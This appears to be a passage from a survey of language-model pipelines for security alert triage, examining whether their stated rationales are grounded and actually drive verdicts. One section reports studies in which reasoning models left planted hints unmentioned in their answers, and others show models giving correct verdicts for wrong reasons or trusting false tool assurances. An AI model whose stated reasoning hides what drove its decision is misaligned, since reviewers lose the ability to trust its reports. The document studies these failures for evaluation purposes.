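Later insider-threat systems add more structure to the findings. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) requires several pieces of evidence before it confirms that a person is a threat. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark with invented company data, requires models to find the evidence in 51 days of raw logs instead of choosing among prepared answers.

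Structured findings are not always easy to check. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) uses two language models. The first reads ten consecutive events from a user's logs and scores 17 indicators between 0 and 1, such as after-hours activity, USB use and access to sensitive files. The second sees only the scores and decides which groups of events are malicious. An after-hours score of 0.8 is the first model's interpretation, though it looks like a measurement, and the prompt instructs that model to give no explanation. A reviewer could more easily check a finding such as "logged in at 01:52".

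The best version had an F1 score of 64.14% on the simulated company's logs, compared with 30.98% for a single model that classified raw entries directly. This difference is not strong support for decomposition, because 46% of the test cases were malicious and a system that called everything malicious would have scored about 63%. The reported precision and recall imply that the best version flagged about 86% of the benign cases. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that detection on a second data set, of network traffic, was no better than chance.

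### Pipelines for code and software packages

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, uses a pipeline to triage alerts about vulnerable code. Its Security Lab scans projects with CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for dangerous patterns, and passes the alerts to the Taskflow Agent. Many of these alerts concern GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts automatically in response to events in a project. If a script puts text from a stranger's contribution into a command, the stranger may be able to run their own code. How much harm this could do depends on what the script can access.

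The Taskflow Agent splits this question into small tasks. One checks which events start the script, what permissions it has and whether the owner has disabled it. Another locates where outside text enters and looks for code that makes the text safe. A third looks for other scripts that call this one. Each task writes notes to a database, and the prompts require file names and line numbers. Later tasks discard alerts with a known innocent explanation, write a report on the rest and reject reports with missing or inconsistent information. A researcher then receives each remaining report with the relevant code.

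GitHub's engineers first had the language model list the events that start a script. It sometimes missed some of them, or gave inconsistent answers about whether the script ran with special privileges. The engineers moved both tasks into ordinary programs and left the model to look for permission checks, which programmers write in too many ways for a fixed search. They replaced the model's interpretations with computed facts wherever they could.

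Reviewers can also correct the agent. When a researcher rejects a report because of a safeguard the agent did not know about, they record the reason, and a later task checks similar alerts against it. For one type of web vulnerability, the agent is prompted to give reasons why an attack might work and why it might fail, to help a person decide. The agent does not try to prove a vulnerability by exploiting it.

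GitHub reports that this work uncovered about 30 real vulnerabilities, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. GitHub's researchers review all the output carefully before they report anything to a project. GitHub doesn't say how many alerts the agent processed or how many real vulnerabilities it dismissed, so the agent's precision and recall are unknown.

*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) describes a system that looks for malicious packages on PyPI, the public library of Python software. A supervising model plans the investigation and delegates to two worker models, one that decodes hidden code and one that looks up web addresses. In a package called libstrreplacecpu, the installation script ran an encoded Windows command. The first worker decoded it and found that it downloaded a program from Dropbox. The supervisor changed its plan and sent the Dropbox address to the second worker, which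 found that seven security vendors had flagged it. A reviewer can decode the same command and look up the same address in a few minutes.

Like GitHub's engineers, Toda and Mori gave ordinary software the work that language models do unreliably. To check a downloaded file, a model would otherwise have to copy the file's digital fingerprint, a long string of random-looking characters, from one tool to another. In CHASE, a single tool calculates the fingerprint and looks it up, so the model never handles it.

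CHASE identified 492 of 500 malicious packages on the first attempt and timed out on the other eight. It raised two false alarms among the 2,475 benign packages it finished analyzing, both over code that was insecure but not malicious. A reviewer could spot this mistake in the rationale, because the finding is correct and only the interpretation is wrong. CHASE reads only the files that run when someone installs or imports a package, so a benign verdict doesn't cover the package's other files.

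Three security professionals compared CHASE's reports on three packages with the source code. They rated how far they could rely on each report for a decision, on a five-point scale. The reports on the two malicious packages each averaged 4.0, and the report on the benign package, which warned about risks that were only theoretical, averaged 3.0. One participant, who tests companies' defences by attacking them, said it was unclear who the recommendations were for. The study did not measure whether the reports led to better verdicts.

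### The same task with and without a pipeline

Eilertsen and colleagues tested how much a pipeline improves verdicts. They took two 30-minute periods of logs from one web server in a public data set. One contained scanning, password guessing and an attempted break-in, and the other contained no attack. They invented an alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour". Each of four language models judged each period 100 times with the full pipeline, which could go back once for more evidence, and 100 times with only the alert and a short statistical overview.

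Each cell gives the number of malicious, benign and uncertain verdicts, in that order:

| Period | Model | Without the workflow | With the workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 1 / 99 | 94 / 0 / 6 |
| Attack | Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 81 / 4 / 15 |
| Attack | GPT-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Attack | Qwen3 30B | 0 / 35 / 65 | 95 / 3 / 2 |
| No attack | Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 14 / 86 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
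| No attack | Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 52 / 48 |
| No attack | GPT-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| No attack | Qwen3 30B | 0 / 63 / 37 | 1 / 85 / 14 |

With the workflow, correct verdicts rose from 0 to 370 out of 400 on the attack, but only from 177 to 226 on the quiet period. The paper's text says the models without the workflow labeled the attack benign, but its table lists 264 of those 400 verdicts as "uncertain". The difference matters in a SOC because an alert marked uncertain would go to an analyst, while one marked benign would probably be closed.

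The prompt instructed the models to use "malicious" and "benign" only when they were confident. GPT-5-mini applied this instruction most strictly. With the workflow, it labeled the attack malicious in every run and the quiet period uncertain in every run, even though it requested more evidence in 98 of the 100 quiet runs. These labels separated the two periods perfectly but would have sent every false alarm to an analyst. Eilertsen and colleagues consider this better than dismissing an attack. That is reasonable, but it would save almost no work in a queue where nearly all alerts are false.

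In the experiment described in Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*, the models without the workflow saw only the overview and never the search results. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from better organisation and how much from more evidence. The article attributes almost all of it to the structure around the model, on the mistaken grounds that both versions had the same data. A fairer comparison would put all the search results into one prompt and ask for a verdict. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 800 runs with the workflow cover only two periods on one server.

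Tsegai and colleagues came closer to a fair test by giving every setup the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same search tools. They used 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, of which 225 came from attacks. The best of the five simpler setups, which made a few searches and answered in one pass, missed 40.4% of the attacks. AIDA missed seven attacks (3.1%) and raised about 12 false alarms.

That drop in missed attacks must have come from how the first model gathered evidence and reached its proposal, because the checking stage only corrected false alarms. The final verdict differed from the first model's proposal in 31 cases, and in all of them the first model had wrongly proposed an attack. Part of the drop may also reflect tuning, since the researchers adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same simulated network. The attacks also had little variety, with two rules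 about failed web requests producing 220 of the 225 attack alerts. Tsegai and colleagues leave the question of how analysts would use the ledger to future work.

Putra, Saputra and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Smart Contract Audits*, followed cases through each stage of a pipeline. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The pipeline detects a vulnerability, explains it, rates its severity and recommends a repair. The alternative was one model that did all four in a single response, after training on the combined task. The table shows how many of 44 vulnerable contracts each approach handled correctly:

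| Stage | Four-stage pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detected | 42 (95.5%) | 34 (77.3%) |
| Correct explanation | 18 (40.9%) | 3 (6.8%) |
| Correct severity | 9 (20.5%) | 3 (6.8%) |
| Correct repair | 7 (15.9%) | 0 (0.0%) |

The paper calculates the repair success rate over the 18 correctly explained cases, so some of the seven correct repairs may be for cases given the wrong severity. Another language model graded the explanations and repairs.

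Putra and colleagues conclude that separating the tasks is "strictly superior", but their pipeline had other advantages. Its explanation model was trained on a larger model's reasoning and wrote five drafts, which a further step checked and combined. In a separate test on 144 cases, a dedicated explanation model was right 11% of the time without these additions and 44% with them. Most of the gap at the explanation stage may therefore come from the additions rather than the split. The models were also very small, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A larger model might do much better with a single prompt.

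The stage-by-stage count shows where this pipeline fails, which a single success rate would not. Of the 37 cases it failed to repair correctly, 24 failed at the explanation stage. The pipeline had correctly detected a vulnerability in each of those 24 contracts, but a developer who relied on its explanation would have looked for the wrong flaw.

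## Whether the stated reasons are true and actually drive the verdict

For those 24 contracts, the pipeline gave the right verdict and the wrong reason. A rationale can also go wrong in less visible ways, and it takes three separate questions to find them:

- Is each finding grounded, meaning that the log, code or record bears it out?
- If the findings are all true, do they support the verdict?
- Does the verdict depend on the findings, or would the system have reached it without them?

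A rationale is faithful only if the verdict depends on what it names.

### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose a system calls the invented laptop alert malicious because the laptop sent 6 gigabytes to an address that no other machine had contacted in 90 days. The firewall log confirms both facts, so the rationale is grounded, and the facts give the verdict some support. A developer then deletes both facts from the input and runs the system again. The verdict is still "malicious" because the model relies on the title of the detection rule behind the alert, "Data theft". The stated reason was true and relevant, but it did not drive the verdict. The system would also call a harmless transfer malicious if its alert had the same title, and the reviewer would have no warning of this.

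If the model had written that it relied on the title, its rationale would have been faithful, and the reviewer could have seen how little that proved. Faithfulness and accuracy are also separate in practice. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) describes models that often misjudged phishing emails even though their explanations matched their predictions fairly well. Wizard 7B's explanations matched its predictions less closely, but it reached 80% accuracy on phishing.

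Findings can also be true without supporting the verdict. *Grounded but Misleading* (An, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes a message warning that a bank account "has been suspended" and asking the reader to update their details. A detector correctly flagged such messages as scams, and a language model then wrote explanations. One explanation described the urgency as a common phishing tactic, while another cited the same words but called them part of a routine security procedure. Both explanations would pass a check of their citations, because every cited word is in the message.

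An and colleagues told the model to write the reassuring explanations, so their study does not measure how often this happens unprompted. Their 28 participants found reassuring explanations with cited evidence fairly well grounded, rating them an average of 3.66 out of 5, but rated them only 3.00 for helpfulness.

### Correct verdicts on code, with the wrong cause

Vulnerable code is useful for testing a model's stated reasons because the repair usually reveals the true cause. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models 114 known vulnerabilities, each with the code before and after the repair. They counted a verdict of "vulnerable" as correct only if the model also named the real root cause. The developers of iAudit, a 2024 system for auditing smart contracts, had already required a correct justification for a verdict to count as correct.

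Of the verdicts that were correct by the usual measure, 30.3% rested on wrong reasoning. GPT-5 compared the models' stated causes with the real ones, and human experts checked 400 of its decisions. The experts disagreed with 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches it reported. If the same error rates apply to the correct verdicts, the true share is closer to 29%.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled a function as vulnerable. The flaw was in a command called strncpy, which read past the end of a piece of memory. The model blamed a different command, sprintf, and called the use of strncpy "good practice". A developer who followed this report would probably have fixed the wrong line and left the flaw in place.

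Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, looked for such errors with a checker called VERA. VERA makes a model fill in a structured record instead of writing prose. The record lists the relevant variables, each point where the program reserves, uses or releases memory, the path the program takes to reach it, and the conclusion. Ordinary software then does most of the checking. It can confirm, for example, that an operation in the record exists in the code and that the verdict agrees with the model's own entries.

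Across six models, errors were about as common behind correct verdicts as behind wrong ones:

| Error in the record | Behind correct verdicts | Behind wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| Undeclared execution path | 23% | 22% |
| Missing step | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong change in the state of memory | 39% | 39% |
| Conclusion that does not follow from the entries | 64% | 59% |

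Some of these may be mistakes in filling in the record, which a model could make even if it understood the code. The paper's abstract also includes the claim that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but its data do not show this. The nearest figure in its table is the 61% of one model's references to outside facts, such as past bug reports, that were wrong.

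A language model may miss many errors when it checks another model's prose explanations. Hu and colleagues report that a model judge reading such explanations missed 87% of the errors that VERA found, but their table of how often the two agreed implies at most 59% to 78%, depending on the judge. The comparison is also uneven, because the judge read prose while VERA read a separate record that the model being checked had produced for the same code. Even so, omissions often make the reasoning wrong, and they are hard to notice in prose.

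### Thirteen models on malicious Python packages

A model can call a package malicious after recognising only one suspicious feature, but it must recognise all of them to explain fully what the package does. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues measured this difference with 13 models in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026). They used 370 malicious packages in which earlier researchers had labelled the harmful lines with 47 types of indicator in seven categories. The types include "shell command execution" and "typosquatting", which means imitating the name of a popular package.

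With the best settings for each model, the average F1 score was 0.91 for deciding whether a package was malicious, 0.75 for naming the categories and 0.52 for naming the indicators. The researchers then sorted 50,892 responses about the malicious packages by what an analyst would have to correct:

| Indicators named in the response | Share of responses | Effort to clean up |
|---|---|---|
| All the real ones and no false ones | 0.3% | None |
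| All the real ones and some false ones | 2.1% | Low |
| Some of the real ones and no false ones | 16.2% | Medium |
| Some of the real ones and some false ones | 73.9% | High |
| None of the real ones | 7.5% | Critical |

More than 80% of responses were therefore rated as needing high or critical effort. Ryan and colleagues assigned these ratings according to the kind of error, and no analyst actually did the work. Packages often contained eight or nine indicators, so a response that found seven, missed one and invented one would fall in the same category as a much worse one. Weighted by how common each indicator was, 70% of the indicators that the models named were real, and the models found 41% of those present.

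Some of the errors came from the labels. In a package called secretinspector, the label included attack code that its author had commented out, so it would not run. The model named a different command that would have run, and Ryan and colleagues concede that its answer was better than the label. Near misses also counted as errors, such as calling a package name "typosquatting" when the label was "combosquatting", a closely related trick.

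The remaining errors follow a pattern that can help a reviewer. The models often reported a "payload dropper", a program that fetches malicious software, when a package merely downloaded something. A reviewer can refute that claim by looking at what the package downloads. The models also missed indicators that depend on facts outside the code, including 75% of the typosquatting. Recognising typosquatting requires a list of popular package names, which these models did not have. A pipeline could supply some of the missing facts by looking them up, as CHASE does with web addresses.

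False indicators are easier to deal with than missing ones, because the reviewer knows from the response where to look. To find what the model missed, the reviewer has to read the package. That was feasible here, since half of the malicious packages had 36 lines of code or fewer, but few reviewers could do it for a large application.

### Auditing Android malware

Large applications are the subject of MalEval, a benchmark that Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?* It contains 230 malicious Android apps, 25 harmless ones and 62 reports by professional malware analysts. Because one report may describe a whole family of related apps, there are fewer reports than malicious apps. The benchmark divides an analyst's work into four tasks:

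- Prioritise the functions in the code that deserve attention.
- Identify the evidence and the functions that contain it.
- Combine the evidence into an account of what the app does.
- Decide whether the app is malicious and, if so, what type of malware it is.

To compare a model's evidence with the analysts' reports, the researchers reduced both to combinations of an action, an asset and a target, such as "steal, credentials, financial app". The action has a weight of 0.6, the asset 0.3 and the target 0.1, and a match needs at least 0.8. A model must therefore get the action and the asset right, but can get the target wrong.

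| Model | Evidence matches the report (F1) | Cited functions support the claim | Behaviours match the report (F1) | Type of malware (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.9% | 58.3% | 36.4% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.4% | 77.5% | 49.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.8% | 82.7% | 54.7% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.6% | 87.5% | 61.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.1% | 69.4% | 55.0% | 7.6% |
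| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2% | 92.1% | 67.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.0% | 86.6% | 60.5% | 32.9% |

Every model scored at least twice as high on naming behaviours as on finding the evidence in the analysts' reports. The scoring partly explains this gap. There are only 12 behaviour labels, such as "privacy stealing", and a model can reach the right one from any of several clues, while the evidence can be any of thousands of combinations of action, asset and target. The app may also lack something that the analysts saw in another member of its family.

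The models usually cited functions that supported their claims, according to three other language models used as judges, but these were often not the functions that revealed the type of attack. Zheng and colleagues read 350 of the reports and found that the most common failures were missing the decisive evidence, failing to connect the pieces into one attack, and assigning the wrong type of malware. In one case, a model described encryption and hidden downloads in an app and called it a trojan, a general term for disguised malware. It missed the fake pages for stealing bank details that made the app a banking trojan. A reviewer who checked each finding in that report would have found nothing false.

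In the first task, the researchers tested whether a model's evidence score depended on the function summaries it had rated most sensitive. They replaced the top 10% with lower-rated summaries and measured how far the score fell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell by 12.3 points, or 41%. Llama 3.1's fell by 1.4 points, or 20%, so most of its few correct answers did not depend on the functions it had ranked highest.

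All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, but newer ones still explain vulnerable code poorly. Hu and colleagues had two experts read explanations from four models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5, for 64 functions before and after repair. The models gave the right verdict 46% to 60% of the time and identified the correct type of flaw in 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions.

Results on logs are more encouraging. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) scored models' explanations against descriptions of the real attacks, and the averages ranged from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5, depending on the task. The scores cover only attacks that the models had detected. A language model assigned the scores, although two of the researchers also rated a sample of 30 and gave slightly higher scores.

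### Removing the evidence to see whether the verdict changes

These studies all compare a rationale with the facts. Testing whether the rationale describes what drove the verdict requires changing the input and running the model again, as Dhanuka and Rastogi did with PROVEX. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) does this with traffic in Modbus, a protocol that power grid equipment uses to exchange readings and commands.

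They reduced each message to a short string of fields, including its direction, command type, length, time since the previous message and any error code. GPT-4o read the string and labelled the message "normal" or "critical". In a second pass, the same model received the string and the label, and had to explain the label without changing it. It copied out the fields it identified as decisive and proposed one edit that should reverse the label.

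The detector was about 98% accurate on both of the data sets they used. Every field that the explanations cited was really in the message, which software can confirm by comparing text. The researchers then altered the messages and sent them back to the detector:

| Test | Change to the message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keep only the cited fields | The verdict stayed the same, with no loss of confidence, in 95.64% of cases |
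| Necessity | Remove the cited fields | The verdict changed in 73.15% of cases |
| Necessity, critical messages only | Remove the cited fields | The verdict changed in 95.27% of cases |
| Necessity, normal messages only | Remove the cited fields | The verdict changed in 44.19% of cases |
| Counterfactual | Make the proposed edit | The verdict changed in 23.43% of cases |

For critical verdicts, the fields cited in the explanation were usually enough to produce the verdict, and removing them usually changed it. But Kong and colleagues do not report what happens when they remove the same number of uncited fields. Each message has so few fields that removing any two or three might often change the verdict.

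The explanations of normal verdicts were much weaker, since more than half of those verdicts stayed the same after the cited evidence was removed. A message can be normal because it contains nothing suspicious, and deleting a field does not change that. The weaker explanations are a problem for anyone looking for missed attacks, because every missed attack has a normal verdict. The overall figure of 73.15% also depends on the mix of cases. It implies that about 57% of the messages were critical. If only 1% were, as in a more realistic queue, the same rates would give about 45%.

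The proposed edits did worst. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) argues that a faithful edit should change the model's answer, but about three-quarters of the proposed edits did not. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) similarly argues that an explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. Some edits may have failed because a message had two suspicious features and the model was allowed to change only one. Removing a single finding from a security alert can mislead in the same way, because if two findings are each enough to justify the verdict, removing either one won't change it, even though the model used both.

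### Explanations that come after the decision

The second pass in the Modbus study received a message and its label, but no record of how the first pass had chosen that label. It generated an explanation of why such a message might receive such a label, and would have done the same for a wrong label because its instructions did not allow it to dispute the label. The detector also wrote a one-sentence rationale during the first pass, but the required format put the label first. Because a language model generates its output in order, the detector had already written the label when it began the rationale.

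An explanation written after the verdict can still be accurate, and the removal tests suggest that it often was for critical messages. One argument for keeping the verdict and the explanation separate is that asking a model to explain its answer can change the answer, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. But the later explanation is a guess about the model's behaviour that someone has to test. If nobody does, a ticket may contain what *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls a "fabricated paper trail".

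Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can also leave out what influenced them. Researchers test for this by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the model mentions it. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 Anthropic study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to do so, mentioning some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. Reasoning models are still more faithful than other language models, according to a review of the research in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

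*Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Overall, the models acknowledged the hints in 69.7% or 82.6% of cases, depending on which of two automatic methods did the scoring. They were less open about hints that involved social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. The place where they acknowledged a hint also mattered a great deal:

| Model | Mentioned the hint in its working | Mentioned the hint in its answer |
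|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These three models had the largest gaps, and the figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search. They are still a reason for a security product to store the model's reasoning if the developer makes it available. A reviewer who sees only the final answer could miss that the model relied on a colleague's note or another tool's severity rating.

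A model's written reasoning can also leave out important parts of its decision. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found cases of this where researchers had not planted a hint. It also cites research in which models answered "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X.

### Who can run which test

A reviewer can check whether a finding is grounded by opening the record it cites. Software can do some of this checking if the findings have a fixed structure. When Hu and colleagues planted errors in their records, the software caught every undeclared path and every contradictory verdict, but only 53% to 68% of the wrong or missing variables and operations. Unsupported assumptions were even harder to catch because a language model had to judge them. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, VERA caught 20% to 47% of them.

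A reviewer can also judge whether the findings support the verdict, and is often better placed to do so than the developer, who does not know, for example, that an employee is in Singapore or that the company has just bought a backup service. The reviewer also has to investigate what the rationale leaves out, as with the banking trojan.

Testing whether a verdict depends on its stated reasons requires changing the input and running the same model again. A developer can do this for thousands of cases with known answers, compare cited evidence with uncited evidence, and plant hints. Most reviewers have only the finished output. Lack of access is a bigger obstacle than time or money, since Kong and colleagues' pipeline took a median of 0.91 seconds per message and cost at most $1.42 per 1,000 messages. A product could let reviewers delete a finding and see whether the verdict changes. A pipeline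 that searches several logs would take longer, and if its answers vary from run to run, the reviewer would need to repeat the test.

A reviewer checking a single alert often does not need the dependence test. If the findings are true and establish an attack, the verdict is justified even if the model reached it in some other way. Dependence matters more for alerts that nobody will check, because a model that reached the right verdict from a rule's title will fail when the title is wrong. An auditor deciding how far to trust those verdicts should therefore ask the developer for removal test results, reported separately for malicious and benign verdicts.

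## How an error in one stage reaches the verdict

An error can occur at any stage of a pipeline. If it produces a false finding that the verdict depends on, the verdict can be wrong too.

Suppose four stages must all be right, each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. All four are then right in about 81% of cases (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81), so nearly one alert in five has an error in at least one stage. For all four to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 98.7% of the time.

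Real errors are not independent. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives the same formula, but only as an "intuition pump", because a model that misreads something early tends to get everything that depends on it wrong. The effect on the total depends on how the developer measured the 95%. If each stage is right on 95% of real alerts, including those where it received bad input, overlapping errors raise the total. The chain is right 95% of the time if the same alerts fail at every stage, and 80% of the time if no alert fails twice. If the developer tested each stage only on correct input, the chain is free of errors 81% of the time, and in many of the other cases later stages work from false input.

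Some errors don't change the verdict. In the laptop example, the verdict would have been the same if the pipeline had counted 3,100 files instead of 3,200. But enough errors do change the verdict that splitting up a task can reduce accuracy. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), pipelines without clear roles and checks were less accurate than one competent model working alone.

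### When a later stage can catch the error

A later stage can catch a false claim most easily while the claim can still be compared with a record. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested this on a chain of four language models that extract figures from company filings, calculate changes, write a report and review it. They altered 346 of the extracted figures and asked GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings, to flag suspicious claims in each stage's output. It flagged 72.0% of the false figures after the first stage, 60.4% after the second and 50.9% after the fourth. In one example, a false cost of $71.2 billion became a percentage increase, then a paragraph about rising costs, which the reviewing model approved.

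An error can reach the verdict unnoticed if a pipeline replaces a wrong count of failed logins with the label "credential abuse", because the reviewer then has no number to compare with the log.

Singh and Pawar also used ordinary software to compare the figures with the filings. When it ran after every stage and passed on corrections, 16.2% of the false figures remained in the final report. When it ran only at the end, 58.4% remained, nearly as many as the 60.7% with no check. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of checking early, because the check at the end could report errors but not correct them. In the first experiment, similar software detected 67.1% of the false figures in the final text. A human reviewer who can change the verdict may therefore gain more from a late check than this result suggests, as long as the report still contains the figures.

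Noticing an error does not guarantee a correct replacement. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) had language models debate or review answers to maths and science questions. When a model changed an answer, the new one was wrong 53% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and the test. A model choosing only between "malicious" and "benign" has better odds, because rejecting the wrong verdict leaves only the right one. Its greater risk is overturning a correct verdict.

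In two of the simpler setups that Tsegai and colleagues compared with AIDA, a model reviewed its own decision in the same conversation and introduced more errors than it fixed. In the first setup, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts and made 79 correct ones wrong. In the second, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong, and the number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67 out of 225. The model made most of its changes in the first setup without any new log records, by reinterpreting what it already had.

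AIDA's separate models avoided this problem, but they can still all rely on the same incomplete evidence. In a test on a second simulated company, the first model searched for a web address that an attacker had requested only once during a scan. The search returned only the original alert. The checking model and the deciding model both accepted this evidence, and AIDA missed the attack.

### False assurances and false alarms

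In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether language models check what another tool reports about code. They ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations from four vendors, using 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from a public collection. Each pair contained a vulnerable function and its repaired version.

Their tool examined each function without running it and wrote notes on risky operations. A note could give an assurance, such as "this value is checked before use", or raise a concern that a check was missing. Liu and Gao then varied the notes in six ways while keeping the code the same. The table gives the results for DeepSeek's deepseek-chat on the first set of 187 pairs:

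| Notes shown to the model | Versions tested | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both | Baseline |
| All the true notes | Both | +2 points, compared with no notes |
| True notes about the code that the repair affected | Both | +6 points, compared with no notes |
| True notes about other code | Both | No change, compared with no notes |
| False assurance that the missing check exists | Vulnerable | −11 points, compared with true notes on the same operations |
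| False alarm that the added check is missing | Repaired | +12 points, compared with true notes on the same operations |

The small gains from true notes were not statistically significant. False assurances made the model clear functions it would otherwise have flagged. False alarms led it to the right place in the code, where it found the supposedly missing check.

Liu and Gao then repeated the comparison on seven more models. In four of them, false assurances significantly lowered detection of real vulnerabilities, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

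Accuracy alone can hide a model's trust in false notes. A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable will not miss much, whatever the notes say, and a false alarm cannot make it much more suspicious. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

- Assurance shift = share of "safe" verdicts with false assurances − share with true notes
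- Alarm shift = share of "vulnerable" verdicts with false alarms − share with true notes

Across the seven new models, the assurance shift averaged +0.11 and the alarm shift averaged −0.06. Liu and Gao wrote down their prediction and analysis before running these models. This makes the result more convincing than the figures for any single model, many of which are based on fewer than 100 functions.

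The models' answers suggest why the two kinds of note had different effects. By a conservative count based on the answers' wording, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, which it often repeated as fact before moving on to other code. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually have found the errors in the assurances if it had checked them.

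Two other results complicate this explanation. On 57 pairs that had both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false assurance for 36 functions and every false alarm for 48. Refuting an assurance may be harder because the model has to establish that a check is absent. The model also rejected 45% of the true concerns, so some of its apparent skill with false alarms may have been a general readiness to dismiss warnings, which would be dangerous in a system that triages alerts.

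### Checking each claim in a separate call

Changing the instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Relabelling assurances as claims "to verify" raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the first set of functions. On new functions, the gain was about 8 points and was no longer statistically significant. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false assurance did not help.

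The most successful method used two calls to the model. In the first, the model checked each note against the code and marked it as confirmed, refuted or unclear. In the second, it audited the function using the confirmed notes and a separate list of the claims that the code contradicted. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, without lowering it when the notes were true. Accuracy for Alibaba's qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

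Hiding the refuted notes helped about half as much in an earlier comparison, so a pipeline should keep refuted findings visible and mark them as refuted. The method needs twice as many calls, and its benefit may be smaller outside this experiment because the functions were short and a model could always disprove the false notes by reading the code it had. It often could not disprove an assurance about another part of the program that way.

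Reviewers most need to check the finding that would justify closing an alert as safe. In the laptop example, this was the finding that an approved backup program had sent the data. It ended the investigation, so a mistake there would have closed the alert on a real attack. Reviewers cannot investigate every reassuring finding in depth, but they can open the record behind this one.

### When several tools agree on a wrong answer

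Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, gave language models the outputs of four intrusion detectors and asked them to classify network connections as benign or as one of five types of attack. The connections came from a public data set recorded in a laboratory in 2017. Zhang then replaced the outputs of one, two or three detectors with the same wrong answer, labelling attacks as benign and benign connections as some type of attack. The false answers had realistic confidence scores, so the scores did not show which answers were false.

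Zhang also built a check that ignored the detectors and compared each connection with known examples. Its score for a label was:

score = distance to the nearest example of any other type ÷ distance to the nearest example of this type

Suppose a connection is 2 units from the nearest known flood attack and 6 units from the nearest example of anything else. The score for "flood" is 3, while the score for "benign" is at most 0.33. A score above 1 supports the label.

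The table shows how often each method gave the right answer when the same detectors were wrong throughout a test. An undecided case counts as an error. The model is Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

| Wrong detectors (of 4) | Model without the check | Model with the check | Fixed rule with the check | Weighted vote including the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
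| 1 | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 29% | 91% | 100% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 87% | 83% | 53% |

The models without the check relied on how many tools agreed. When they adopted a false answer, 95% of their rationales cited that number. When they declined to decide, 94% cited conflict between the tools, sometimes even when three of the four agreed. They also struggled without tampering. On 300 connections where the detectors disagreed, Llama-3.1-8B declined to decide 63% of the time, although a simple statistical vote was at least 99% accurate.

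Models that were given the check could still misread it. An earlier version of Zhang's system also gave the models SHAP contributions, and they adopted the false label in 307 of the cases where they were asked to resolve a conflict. The check supported the true label in all 307, but 88% of the rationales cited it as support for the false one. In those cases, a reviewer who read only the rationale would have seen a wrong verdict that appeared to be backed by an independent test.

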